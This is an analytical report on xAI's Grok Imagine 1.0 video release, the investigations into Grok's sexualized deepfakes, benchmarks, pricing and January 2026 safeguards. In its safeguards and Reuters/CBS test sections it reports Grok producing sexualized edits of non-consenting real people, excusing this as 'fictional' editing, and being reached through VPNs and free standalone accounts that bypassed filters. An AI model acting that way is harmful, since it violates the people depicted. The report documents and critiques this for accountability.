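The test in Article 34 is a release's likely effect on risk, whatever the company calls it. X could argue that version 1.0 was an upgrade to a tool it had offered since the previous summer, not a new function. The argument has some force, because a duty to reassess every model update would be unworkable. But a tool that makes longer or more convincing videos of real people, with speech, can do damage that its predecessor could not.

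The word "critical" is harder to apply because Article 34 does not define it. The Commission was already treating Grok's functions on X as having a critical impact on the platform's risk profile. If image editing meets that threshold, video generation seems unlikely to fall well below it, at least while the Commission was still examining whether X's mitigation worked. X could argue that the limits it introduced in January kept the additional risk small.

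X therefore probably needed to assess the video generator before offering it to users in the EU, or at least to document why the January limits made a new assessment unnecessary. The Canadian commissioner found that X Corp. had no privacy assessment covering Grok Imagine until March 2026. That gives some reason to doubt that X did either, though the finding concerns a different law and a different kind of assessment. The Commission's announcement predates version 1.0 and does not mention it, so the opening of the case is not evidence that the Commission considered the release unlawful.

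### Canada, Ireland, Japan and India

Canada's privacy commissioner was investigating both X Corp. and xAI, which made the Canadian case broader than Ofcom's. The commissioner was examining whether the companies had complied with Canada's privacy law for businesses when Grok used people's photos and likenesses to make sexualized images of them. The commissioner can't fine companies under that law, but publishes findings and recommendations and can go to the Federal Court if a company doesn't follow the recommendations.

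Irish police said on 14 January that they had about 200 investigations into Grok-generated images. News reports at the time described these as child abuse cases. By early March the police had 244 investigations, of which only about half concerned CSAM, so the news reports' description was probably too broad. The force's cybercrime bureau also confirmed an ongoing investigation into Grok.

On 9 January, Japan's Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and gave them written questions. A week later, the minister Kimi Onoda said X had not replied. The government could follow up with "administrative guidance" under Japan's AI Promotion Act, but such guidance isn't binding and the Act contains no penalties.

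In India, member of parliament Priyanka Chaturvedi asked the IT ministry to review Grok's safety mechanisms, and CalMatters listed Indian regulators among those that had objected to the images. Neither her request nor the regulators' objections establish that India had a formal investigation open on 2 February, so this section does not count India.

### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

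Three governments cut off access to Grok before completing any investigation. Indonesia acted first, on 10 January. Asia News Network (2026) reported that its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and that the ministry summoned X officials to discuss them. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access a day later. Storyboard18 reported that the regulator had already said it was investigating online harms linked to X. The Philippines followed on 16 January, relying on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime.

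CalMatters describes the Indonesian and Malaysian measures as bans on X. They were blocks on Grok, and X itself remained available.

The three blocks were short, and all had ended by the time Grok Imagine 1.0 was released. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia did so on 23 January, after X announced additional safety measures. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, the day before the release.

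Blocking seems to have produced commitments within days, far faster than any of the formal investigations could have reached a decision. But each government blocked Grok for all its users, whatever they used it for, and restored access because of promises and new measures before anyone could know their lasting effect.

### The Paris search and the new UK investigations on 3 February

The day after the release, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office searched X's Paris offices with the gendarmerie's cybercrime unit (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Europol sent an analyst to help on site (Eurasia Review, *Europol Supports French Investigation Into Alleged Criminal Activity Linked To Platform X*).

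The prosecutor also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called X employees as witnesses that week. The office described Musk and Yaccarino as the people who ran X, in fact and in law, at the time of the alleged offences. Yaccarino had left in 2025, before users posted large numbers of Grok's images on X that December, so the summons must be based at least partly on earlier events.

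By then the investigation covered seven offences: the two from July 2025, complicity in possessing CSAM, complicity in distributing it, sexual deepfakes, denial of crimes against humanity, and running an illegal online platform as part of an organized group. The prosecutor called the approach "constructive" and said the aim was to make X comply with French law. The Parquet de Paris later announced that in May the prosecutor had asked investigating judges to take over the case.

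X denied any wrongdoing, DW reported. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it called the case a "politicised criminal investigation" into alleged manipulation of algorithms and data extraction, and accused the prosecutor of targeting French staff to pressure managers in the United States. X's description of the allegations fits the case as it stood in July 2025 and leaves out the sexual images. The prosecutor had called the employees only as witnesses, which is consistent with X's claim that they were not the focus but doesn't show that the search was meant to pressure managers.

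The prosecutor's statement does not link the search to Grok Imagine 1.0. A search involving several police bodies takes preparation, so this one was very unlikely to be a reaction to a product released the previous day.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened formal investigations into X and xAI on the same day. AML Intelligence reported that the ICO was examining how Grok handled personal data in connection with sexualized images. This question differs from Ofcom's because data protection law applies to the use of someone's photo to make a new image, even if nobody posts the result. The ICO could therefore examine private use of Grok as well as the public feed. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

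The ICO's case also put xAI under formal investigation in Britain, where Ofcom had so far opened a case only against X. The ICO opened its case after xAI released version 1.0. The French case was already open at the release, although the search and the summonses came later. The table below lists each investigation by the date the authority opened it or extended it to Grok's images, and leaves out the Irish police cases.

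| Date in 2026 | Authority | Investigated | Main legal question | Maximum penalty | Open at release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutor | X and individuals | Criminal responsibility for sexual deepfakes and other offences | Two years in prison and €60,000 for the deepfake offence | Yes, as part of a 2025 case |
| 12 January | Ofcom | X | Duties on illegal content and children's safety | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Yes |
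| 14 January | California attorney general | xAI | Creating or facilitating explicit deepfakes and CSAM | $50,000 per violation with malice, under the deepfake law | Yes |
| January | Canadian privacy commissioner | X Corp. and xAI | Compliance with privacy law | No fine | Yes |
| 26 January | European Commission | X | Assessing and reducing Grok's risks | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Yes |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner | X and xAI | Lawful use of personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover | No |

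## What xAI released on 28 January and 2 February 2026

On 28 January 2026, two days after the European Commission opened its case, xAI began selling access to a new video model through its API. On 2 February it released Grok Imagine 1.0 to the public. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* treats the two as a single release, and they probably used the same model, but only version 1.0 was for people using Grok directly.

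### The API

The model can make clips with sound from text or a still image, and it can also edit existing video. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) advertises adding, removing and swapping objects, changing a scene's weather or time of day, redrawing footage in another style, and animating a character with the user's own performance.

Of these functions, editing seems the most relevant to the investigations, because it can start from footage of a particular person.

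The customer's software sends a request, receives an ID number, and uses it to collect the finished video. According to TestingCatalog, customers could choose a length of 1 to 15 seconds and a resolution of 480p or 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels). An edited clip keeps the length of the original. In November 2026, xAI's *Grok Imagine API* product page listed a maximum length of 8.7 seconds for those originals.

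Five other companies (Fal, ComfyUI, InVideo, Flora and HeyGen) were adding the model to their own products, so people could use it without opening X or Grok. xAI's announcement quotes praise from all five. InVideo liked that Grok could make visuals that are "creatively restrictive to make using other models". InVideo may only have meant unusual styles, but it was an odd quote for xAI to publish while Grok's sexualized images were under investigation.

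xAI disclosed nothing about the model's underlying technology or how it built the model, as *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the training data included sexual material. Former staff had told the Washington Post that xAI relaxed its rules on such material in 2025.

### Grok Imagine 1.0

xAI announced version 1.0 in a short post on X, which TechSpot reproduces. The post promised ten-second videos, 720p resolution and "dramatically better audio". Musk shared it and wrote that version 1.0 was "now in wide release", which suggests that some users already had it. Earlier versions made shorter clips at lower quality, according to Storyboard18.

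xAI also said that the model followed instructions more closely and understood follow-up requests, so users could adjust a clip without starting again. Among the everyday uses it suggested was animating old family photos, eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) reports. So xAI was promoting the tool for pictures of real people, though for an innocent purpose.

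The apps limited clips to ten seconds, while the API allowed fifteen. Oliver Campbell, who works for the games company Capcom, posted a clip that mixed a cartoon character with realistic footage and said the picture got "very messy at 10 seconds". TechSpot also noticed poor lip syncing in xAI's own demonstration videos. The limit applied only to single clips, and Dogan Ural, xAI's creative ambassador, joined several into a 50-second film in which the main character looked the same throughout.

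### Blind rankings

Most of the independent evidence about the model's quality comes from two websites, Artificial Analysis and LMArena. Both rank models by blind votes, a method that Contrary Research describes for LMArena's chatbot rankings. For video, a voter watches two clips that different models made from the same prompt and picks the better one without knowing which model made which.

The sites convert the votes into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, if two models have scores A and B, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

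1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent.

Artificial Analysis ranked Grok Imagine first in both text-to-video and image-to-video at launch. xAI's table of the text-to-video results puts Google's Veo 3.1 Fast fourth, Google's Veo 3 fifth and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro ninth, but skips second and third place. Those were probably Runway Gen-4.5 and Kling 2.5 Turbo, which *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* names first among the models that Grok beat. (Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI publishes that article, has a personal investment in Artificial Analysis, which the article discloses.)

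Kling 2.5 Turbo makes silent videos, so the voters probably judged the videos without sound. If so, the first-place ranking is not evidence of the "dramatically better audio" that xAI advertised a few days later.

LMArena's results were closer. Its voters put Grok first in image-to-video, with 1,400 points to Veo 3.1's 1,395. In text-to-video, Grok came fourth with 1,362, behind Veo 3.1 on 1,371 and Sora 2 Pro on 1,369. A five-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model about 50.7 percent of the time, and a nine-point lead means about 51.3 percent. These results suggest only that Grok was about as good as the best models from Google and OpenAI.

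These rankings, from late January and early February 2026, soon went out of date. By June, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* ranked the same Grok model 11th for videos with sound and fourth for videos without. Six of the ten models above it for videos with sound had come out since the start of February. xAI's product page still showed the January ranking in November, when the company was also selling version 1.5.

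Artificial Analysis has since changed its method too. In June it was still ranking models by its users' votes, so the January result was probably also based on public votes. As of December 2026, its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* counts only votes from private evaluators the company has screened.

### xAI's editing tests

xAI ran its own comparisons of video editing, in which human raters judged clips side by side. The source videos and editing instructions came from a test set called IVEBench. The raters preferred Grok to Runway Aleph 64.1 percent of the time and to Kling o1 57 percent of the time.

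Grok's advantage was larger for consistency than for following instructions. Against Kling o1, it won 60.6 percent of comparisons on consistency and 53.1 percent on following instructions.

xAI did not publish the number of raters or votes, or state whether the raters knew which model had made each clip. The number of votes matters most for the narrow results. With fewer than about 1,000 independent votes, 53.1 percent would be within the range that chance could produce between two equally good models. About 200 votes would be enough to make 57 percent convincing. These tests are weaker evidence than the blind rankings, since the company selling the model chose the rivals and ran the comparison.

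### Price and speed

xAI charged API customers $4.20 per minute of video, or 70 cents for a ten-second clip. The Rundown AI compared this on 30 January with $12 a minute for Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro. The table adds Kling 2.5 Turbo and the average generation times that Artificial Analysis measured, as *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports them.

| Model | Price per minute, early 2026 | Ten-second clip | Average time to make a video |
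|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | $4.20 | $0.70 | 110.1 seconds |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo (no sound) | $4.20 | $0.70 | 89.2 seconds |
| Veo 3.1 | $12 | $2.00 | Not reported |
| Sora 2 Pro | $30 | $5.00 | 448.4 seconds |

Grok looks especially cheap next to Sora 2 Pro because Sora 2 Pro was OpenAI's premium model. In June, Artificial Analysis listed a standard version of Sora 2 at $6 a minute, or $1 for ten seconds. It listed Veo 3.1 at $24 a minute, twice the price in the launch reports, possibly because it priced video at 1080p where a model offered it. The comparison with Sora is now dated, since OpenAI decided in March to discontinue Sora, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026).

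xAI's post on X called the API "the world's fastest, and most powerful video API". Artificial Analysis's measurements don't support "fastest". Kling 2.5 Turbo was quicker than Grok, and Vidu Q2 needed only 39.1 seconds, about a third of Grok's time. The published averages do not specify how long the videos were, so the comparison is rough.

xAI also timed the models itself. It ran ten prompts ten times on each model, asked for eight seconds of video at 720p, and reported the median time. It reached Grok, Veo and Sora through their makers' own cloud services but tested every other model through the reseller fal.ai. Any delay at fal.ai would therefore have counted against those models.

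### The claim of 1.245 billion videos

According to the launch post, Grok Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days. That is about 41.5 million a day.

Nearly all of these videos must have been made before the wide release of version 1.0, so the number reflects demand for the earlier product. Ethan He of xAI nevertheless credited them to "Grok Imagine 1.0" in a post that KOCPC reproduces. He said the total exceeded the combined total for Sora, Veo and others, but gave no figures for those rivals.

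The total is large but not implausible. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, reports 89 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of December 2025 and 117 million at the end of March 2026. That is 11 to 14 videos per user per month. Many of those users presumably made no videos, so those who did must have made considerably more. xAI did not say whether the total included API customers' videos, or clips that its filters blocked after they were generated.

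The 30 days began around the start of January, so they include most of the first week, when sexualized images were flooding X, and more than a week before X announced its wider restrictions on 14 January. xAI didn't break down the 1.245 billion videos by content, so the figure can't confirm whether much of the total was sexual. Nor did xAI say how many videos people made on X, in standalone Grok or through the API. If one video in a hundred was sexualized, the total would be more than 12 million, but nobody outside the company can say whether the real share was higher or lower.

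The January counts don't help much either, since they covered only public still images. At a staff meeting in February, executives said that Grok Imagine was making 50 million videos a day and had made more than 6 billion images in 30 days, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*. That is more than 200 million images a day. At the height of the surge, the @Grok account was posting about 490,000 images a day, roughly 0.25% of that. If xAI's number is right, the New York Times and the CCDH measured a tiny, public part of what Grok produced, and most of the rest was private.

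### Who could use version 1.0 without paying

Sources differ on whether version 1.0 was free. On launch day, Social Media Today described it as a tool for paying X users. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists it as free for "X Basic and Premium users", with longer videos for Premium. Basic is also the name of X's cheapest paid subscription, so "free" could mean that subscribers paid nothing extra.

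Reports from before and after the launch suggest that people could make some videos for free on Grok's separate website and app. After X limited the @Grok account's image tools to subscribers in January, CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that the website and app still offered free image and video generation. In March, CTech reported that users were complaining about new restrictions on the free tier, so some free use had probably continued until then.

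It is likely that on 2 February people without a subscription could make videos at grok.com or in the Grok app, but could not get images from the @Grok account. It is less clear whether free users could make videos of the full ten seconds. The difference between free and paid access matters for enforcement as well as cost, because subscribers leave payment details that can help the police identify them.

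### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

Musk announced on Monday, 2 February, that SpaceX had bought xAI. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share.

Most reports date Grok Imagine 1.0 to that Monday too, and copies of xAI's post are dated 2 February. CNET's *After Rampant AI-Powered Abuse, Grok Doubles Down With a New Video Generator* dates the release to Sunday. Both dates would be right if xAI posted late on Sunday evening in the United States, when it was already Monday in Europe. The release and the purchase were at most about a day apart. Reuters had reported the merger plans the week before, and nothing in the coverage suggests that xAI timed one announcement to fit the other.

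Musk's announcement of the purchase focused on data centres in space. Fortune (2026) noted that it did not mention Grok, xAI's main product. xAI's holding company had billions of dollars in debt and faced growing regulatory scrutiny over the sexualized images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026).

The purchase may have increased the fines that X and xAI could face, because several of the laws cap fines at a share of worldwide revenue. SpaceX's prospectus lists 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion for the AI business, which includes X, and $18.7 billion for the whole group. The EU's maximum fine of 6 percent would be about $190 million if based on the AI business's revenue and $1.1 billion if based on the group's. Whether a regulator can count the parent company's revenue depends on the law and on how much control the parent has, and X would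 have a strong reason to contest the larger figure.

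## Safeguards in force at the release

xAI's launch post for Grok Imagine 1.0 did not mention safeguards. Some did apply on 2 February. xAI and X had written rules on sexual content, Musk had described in public how much nudity Grok should allow, and the companies had restricted Grok's image tools several times in January. But the restrictions that X announced that month applied mainly to the @Grok account, and none of them covered standalone Grok. That was where xAI sent people to try version 1.0, since eWeek reports that the company invited users to test it at grok.com.

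### The written rules

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applied to consumers, developers and businesses, so it covered the API as well as the apps. Besides pornographic depictions of real people, it prohibited sexualizing children and violating anyone's privacy or right to publicity (the right to control the use of one's likeness). Users also had to respect xAI's guardrails and not mislead people about where an image came from. xAI said it reported suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house. This version took effect in January 2025, and xAI may have amended it before releasing version 1.0.

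Because the 2025 text used the word "pornographic", xAI could argue that it didn't cover a bikini picture, although the privacy clause might still have applied. The version of 14 August 2026, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which carries a later company name, is much more specific than the 2025 text. It bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other change that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

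X's policy *Private Content* (2024) banned sharing sexual, nude or intimate media without the permission of the person shown. Its examples included hidden-camera footage and pictures that put someone's face on another person's nude body, but not Grok's typical edit, which kept the person and changed the clothes. X also banned sharing pictures of private individuals without their permission, but it exempted media that was already publicly available. Many of the photos that people asked Grok to alter were ones women had posted themselves. X could have applied the exemption because the original photos were public, or decided that it didn't apply because the altered pictures were new.

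X wrote these rules for users who post images, but the account that posted millions of pictures that winter belonged to xAI. The rules covered only sharing, so making a sexual image of someone in a private chat did not break them. X often wanted to hear from the person shown, or a representative, before it acted, because it allows consensual pornography and can't always tell whether someone consented. By August 2026, X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) also prohibited using AI to create sexual images of people without their consent, or trying to.

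According to Quartz, the adult content policy that X introduced in 2024 allowed consensual nudity and sexual behaviour, including AI-generated material, under a content warning. If that policy was still unchanged in February 2026, a user could make a sexual video of a fictional adult in Grok Imagine and post it on X with a warning.

### Musk's distinction between real and imaginary people

On 14 January, Musk said that with adult content switched on, Grok should allow nude upper bodies of imaginary adults but not of real people, according to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*. TechCentral.ie reports that he compared this to what American cinemas show under an R rating. By that standard, Grok should not have produced the topless video of Taylor Swift that The Verge got in August 2025.

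To follow the rule, Grok has to determine whether a person is real. That is fairly easy when a user types a description without naming anyone. When a user uploads a photograph, it is safer to assume that it shows a real person, even if Grok can't identify them.

CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reports that Grok told a reporter in late January that it did not know who was in the photo, "and that's exactly why I treat this as fictional/fun image editing". A chatbot's explanation of itself doesn't establish that xAI had such a policy, but Grok did make the edit. A rule that protects only people Grok recognizes would leave out nearly everyone who isn't famous.

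### The paywall of 8–9 January

X's first restriction limited image generation and editing through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date it to Thursday, 8 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that on Friday, 9 January, users on X were getting replies from Grok that they needed a subscription. A change late on Thursday in the United States would explain both dates.

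X later said that payment added "an extra layer of protection" by helping it hold people accountable if they used the account to break the law or X's rules. The number of images from the account fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues. But holding people accountable depended on somebody following up each case.

A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office said that X had simply turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. Experts quoted in Wired's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem* called this the "monetization of abuse". Wired also found that people were still using Grok to make undressing images on X after the change.

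*Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for children, also accuses xAI of profiting from the surge. But it incorrectly says that xAI moved image generation behind SuperGrok, the subscription for standalone Grok. Bloomberg Law reported that the standalone app still made pictures for free. Since nobody who wanted such an image had to pay for it, the accusation is a little weaker, and the paywall looks worse as a safeguard.

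### The edit ban and the geoblock of 14 January

On 14 January X announced two further limits in a post from its safety account. Peters (2026) quotes the post in full in *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*, an article for The Verge.

One limit barred all users, including subscribers, from using the @Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X later described the ban as global. X may have introduced it slightly before the announcement, since Peters notes that The Telegraph had already reported on Tuesday, 13 January, that Grok was censoring its responses to such requests.

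The other limit was a geoblock. X said it now stopped all users from generating images of real people "in bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" through the @Grok account and in Grok in X, wherever doing so was illegal. It did not list the countries, so outsiders could not tell where the geoblock was supposed to apply.

Without a list of the countries where X applied the geoblock, it is unclear whether the block covered Britain when version 1.0 was released on 2 February. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime there, whether the image was real or AI-generated. Creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). X could therefore have left Britain out if it applied the geoblock only where making such images was illegal. However, Prime Minister Keir Starmer told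 Parliament on 14 January that he had been informed X was acting to comply fully with UK law, which suggests that X meant to include Britain.

Some news reports made the limits sound broader than they were. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* correctly separates the ban on edits from the geoblock on generated images, but describes the ban as if it covered all of Grok's altered images worldwide. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, presents the announcement as a measure against spicy mode. X's post did not mention spicy mode, video or the "Edit Image" button.

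### The measures xAI dated to 20 January

xAI later described another set of measures, which X's public announcement had not included. At a Dutch court hearing in March, its lawyers said that it had had "stringent safeguards" in place since 20 January, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). The date fits what the companies told Canada's privacy commissioner, that xAI blocked sexualized images of identifiable people in Grok in X and standalone Grok six days after doing so on the @Grok account.

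If so, the safeguards on release day were broader than any X had announced. But PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that xAI told the court its measures covered Grok in X and the chatbot at grok.com, and that it was less clear whether they covered the standalone app. The table shows which of the four places each restriction covered.

| Restriction | @Grok account | Grok in X | Standalone Grok | API |
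|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paywall, 8–9 January | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, 14 January | Yes, worldwide | Not included in the announcement | Not included in the announcement | Not mentioned |
| Geoblock on images of real people in bikinis or underwear, 14 January | Yes, where illegal | Yes, where illegal | No | Not mentioned |
| Further safeguards, 20 January, according to xAI | Already restricted | Yes | Yes at grok.com; less clear for the app | Unknown |

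The API column is the least certain. xAI began selling its video model through the API on 28 January, eight days after the date it gave for the last of these measures. It may have applied the same filters to customers' requests, but customers could not tell from its announcement.

### Tests by reporters in January

The restrictions worked best on the @Grok account. Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January it was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, although it still dressed them in other close-fitting clothes. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which carries a Reuters investigation, also reports that the account was producing far fewer images than before. This was an improvement because the account posted its images publicly.

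Standalone Grok, however, still produced revealing images. On the evening of the announcement, The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to make revealing pictures of a person in a bikini. The next day, Gizmodo got grok.com to produce a picture of Musk in a bikini and found that the site would also remove the bikini. Musk is so recognizable that the picture could hardly have passed as one of an imaginary adult. Common Sense Media also found on 15 January that a free account could still produce revealing deepfakes fairly easily.

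The "Edit Image" button caused a similar problem on X itself. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (AP, 2026) reports that on the morning of 15 January the button was still open to free users, as were the standalone app and website. The tool also generated pictures of people in bikinis for a free account based in California. Neither result strictly contradicts X's announcement, though someone reading that week's headlines would probably have expected different results. The paywall covered only images made through the @Grok account, and a bikini picture is not necessarily illegal in California.

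All of those tests came before 20 January, so xAI could say that it closed the gaps afterwards. A CBS News test on 26 January is harder to explain that way. A CBS reporter agreed to be the subject, and colleagues asked Grok to edit the reporter's photo. Grok produced images of the reporter in transparent swimwear, both in the free standalone app and in the version for verified users on X. CBS ran the test on a device in Britain and also used a virtual private network to make the device appear to be in Belgium and the United States. The edits worked in every case. Six days after the date xAI gave for its stringent safeguards, they did not stop a simple edit of a real person's photo. If X's geoblock covered Britain, it did not stop the edit there either.

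A later test by The Verge may be the closest in time to the release. A male reporter uploaded photos of himself, and Grok removed his clothing for free in its app, within X and on its website, which did not require an account. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok rarely resisted, though it sometimes blurred the result, and that it added visible genitals he hadn't asked for. The article does not date the test but mentions that Indonesia had lifted its block, which happened on 1 February.

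Engadget's headline raises the possibility that xAI had protected women better than men, which is plausible because most of the public complaints concerned women. But the reporter tested only pictures of himself, so his results can't show how Grok treated photos of women. The Reuters tests included photos of both men and women.

None of these outlets published how many requests it made or how many failed. Their tests show that the gaps existed in particular places on particular days, but not how often an ordinary user would have got past the safeguards.

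### The Reuters tests

Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February, the day after version 1.0 came out. For the article, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented situations in which the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

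In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82 percent. In 31 of those 45 attempts, the reporters warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they told it that they would use the pictures to degrade the person. The warnings often failed to stop Grok, but Reuters did not report how many of the failed attempts included them, so it is impossible to calculate whether they made Grok less likely to produce the images.

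Reuters repeated the exercise on 27–28 January, five days after first asking the companies for comment. Grok produced sexualized images in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67 percent. The two rounds happened to take place before and after 20 January, so comparing them gives a rough check on the measures xAI said it introduced that day.

The success rate fell by 14 percentage points, which looks like progress. To see whether chance could explain it, suppose that Grok's true rate was the same in both rounds. The best estimate of that rate is the combined result, 74 of 98, or 75.5 percent. Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives

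z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 1.64.

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.10). Researchers usually require a chance of one in twenty or less before treating a difference as real. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Some of the requests were follow-ups in a single conversation, and if Reuters counted those separately, the uncertainty is greater. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate reflected a change to the model, a policy change or randomness.

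xAI may have improved Grok between the two rounds, but the samples are too small to establish that. Any improvement still left a serious problem. The 95 percent interval for Grok's compliance rate in the second round is roughly 53 to 80 percent, so even at the low end it would have complied with more than half of such requests.

Grok seldom refused outright. Of the 24 attempts that produced no sexualized image of the subject, only seven ended with a message calling the request inappropriate. In the rest, Grok gave no response, returned a generic error, or drew a different, apparently invented person. Some of these results may have come from filters that gave no notice, and others may have come from ordinary faults, which can't be relied on as a safeguard.

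Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. The refusals show that chatbots of the time could reject such requests, and that xAI either hadn't built an equally strict filter for Grok or had chosen a looser one.

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't produce any. Their results therefore don't show that Grok was still making the kind of image the Take It Down Act covers. The published account also doesn't specify whether they used Grok in X or standalone Grok, so the results can't show whether the geoblock worked.

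The second round of Reuters tests ended five days before xAI released version 1.0 and covered still images. The safeguards on video could have been stricter or weaker, since the two tools had differed before. In August 2025, Grok's image generator refused requests for nudity while its video tool added nudity without being asked. The tests do show how Grok treated photos of real people in the week that xAI began selling its new video model.

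### Reactions from governments and regulators

Officials mostly welcomed the January restrictions, at least at first. Ofcom called X's measures "a welcome development", and Starmer's spokesperson said the British government gave them a "qualified welcome". The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she would not rest until all platforms met their legal duties. But TechCentral.ie called the response from Irish politicians "scathing".

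California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, urged xAI to make sure Grok's editing functions caused no further harassment of women and girls. The European Commission said only that it would "carefully assess these changes". By 26 January it had the CBS News results, and a spokesperson told CBS that this was "precisely why" the Commission had opened an investigation that day.

Most of the favourable reactions came within about a day of X's announcement, before officials could have tested the measures for long. They also concerned the @Grok account, and later evidence about the account supports them. Ofcom, for instance, specifically welcomed measures to prevent people from using the account to create intimate images.

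The standalone Grok app was harder to regulate. The Commission confirmed to CBS News that its case under the Digital Services Act did not cover it. Ofcom described a similar difficulty on 3 February. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that makes an image in a private conversation, without searching the web or showing the result to other users, generally falls outside the Act unless the image is pornographic. Even then, the duty is to keep children from seeing it.

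Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate standalone Grok's creation of illegal images. It was still demanding answers from xAI and considering whether to investigate the company's compliance with the age-check requirements for pornography. Other laws did apply, including data protection law and the criminal law on sexual images. But standalone Grok, which had the fewest announced restrictions of any version, also had the fewest duties under the two main laws on online platforms.

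### Age checks

Common Sense Media tested Grok with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. It found that the website didn't ask for a user's age. The mobile app asked, but accepted whatever the user entered, and Grok ignored other clues, such as a user mentioning school. xAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Apple's App Store rated the app 13+.

Users who said they were under 18 got a restricted version with fewer chat modes. Grok also had a "Kids Mode", but Common Sense Media found that sexualized images still got through when it was on. In January, a coalition of nearly 30 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and the Grok app from their stores.

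These findings date from around mid-January, and xAI could have added a stricter age check before 2 February, but neither its launch post nor its API announcement mentioned one. The Verge's later test also makes a strict check unlikely, because the website edited photos for someone who wasn't logged in, which left xAI little chance of learning that user's age. Britain had required "highly effective" age checks for pornography since July 2025, and asking users to enter a birth year falls well short of that.

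xAI would have to rely on other companies to check the ages of people who made videos through products that used its API, because those people were the other companies' customers. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy required business customers to follow its general rules on sexual content, but it did not require them to verify anyone's age.

### Safety documentation for version 1.0

Many AI developers release a new system with a model card, a document that describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. xAI does not appear to have published one for the release of Grok Imagine 1.0. No description of the model's video filters, notice about watermarks or account of safety testing has been found from that time. xAI's API announcement discusses quality, price and speed at length, with rankings for each, but doesn't mention safety.

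xAI had some filters, since Grok blurred certain results and blocked others, so the missing documents don't prove that there were no safeguards. But without a description, nobody outside the company could know what the video tool was supposed to refuse, whether it screened the uploaded photo, the request or the finished clip, or whether the January measures applied to it. Regulators can demand this information, but journalists and the people in the pictures can't.

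When OpenAI launched its own video generator, Sora 2, it published a statement promising that every video would carry visible and invisible signs of its origin, including a visible watermark at launch and metadata in C2PA, an industry format that records where a file came from. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the promise about metadata based on tests of some of the videos. Even if the post is right, OpenAI had made a specific claim that outsiders could check, whereas xAI made no comparable claim for version 1.0.

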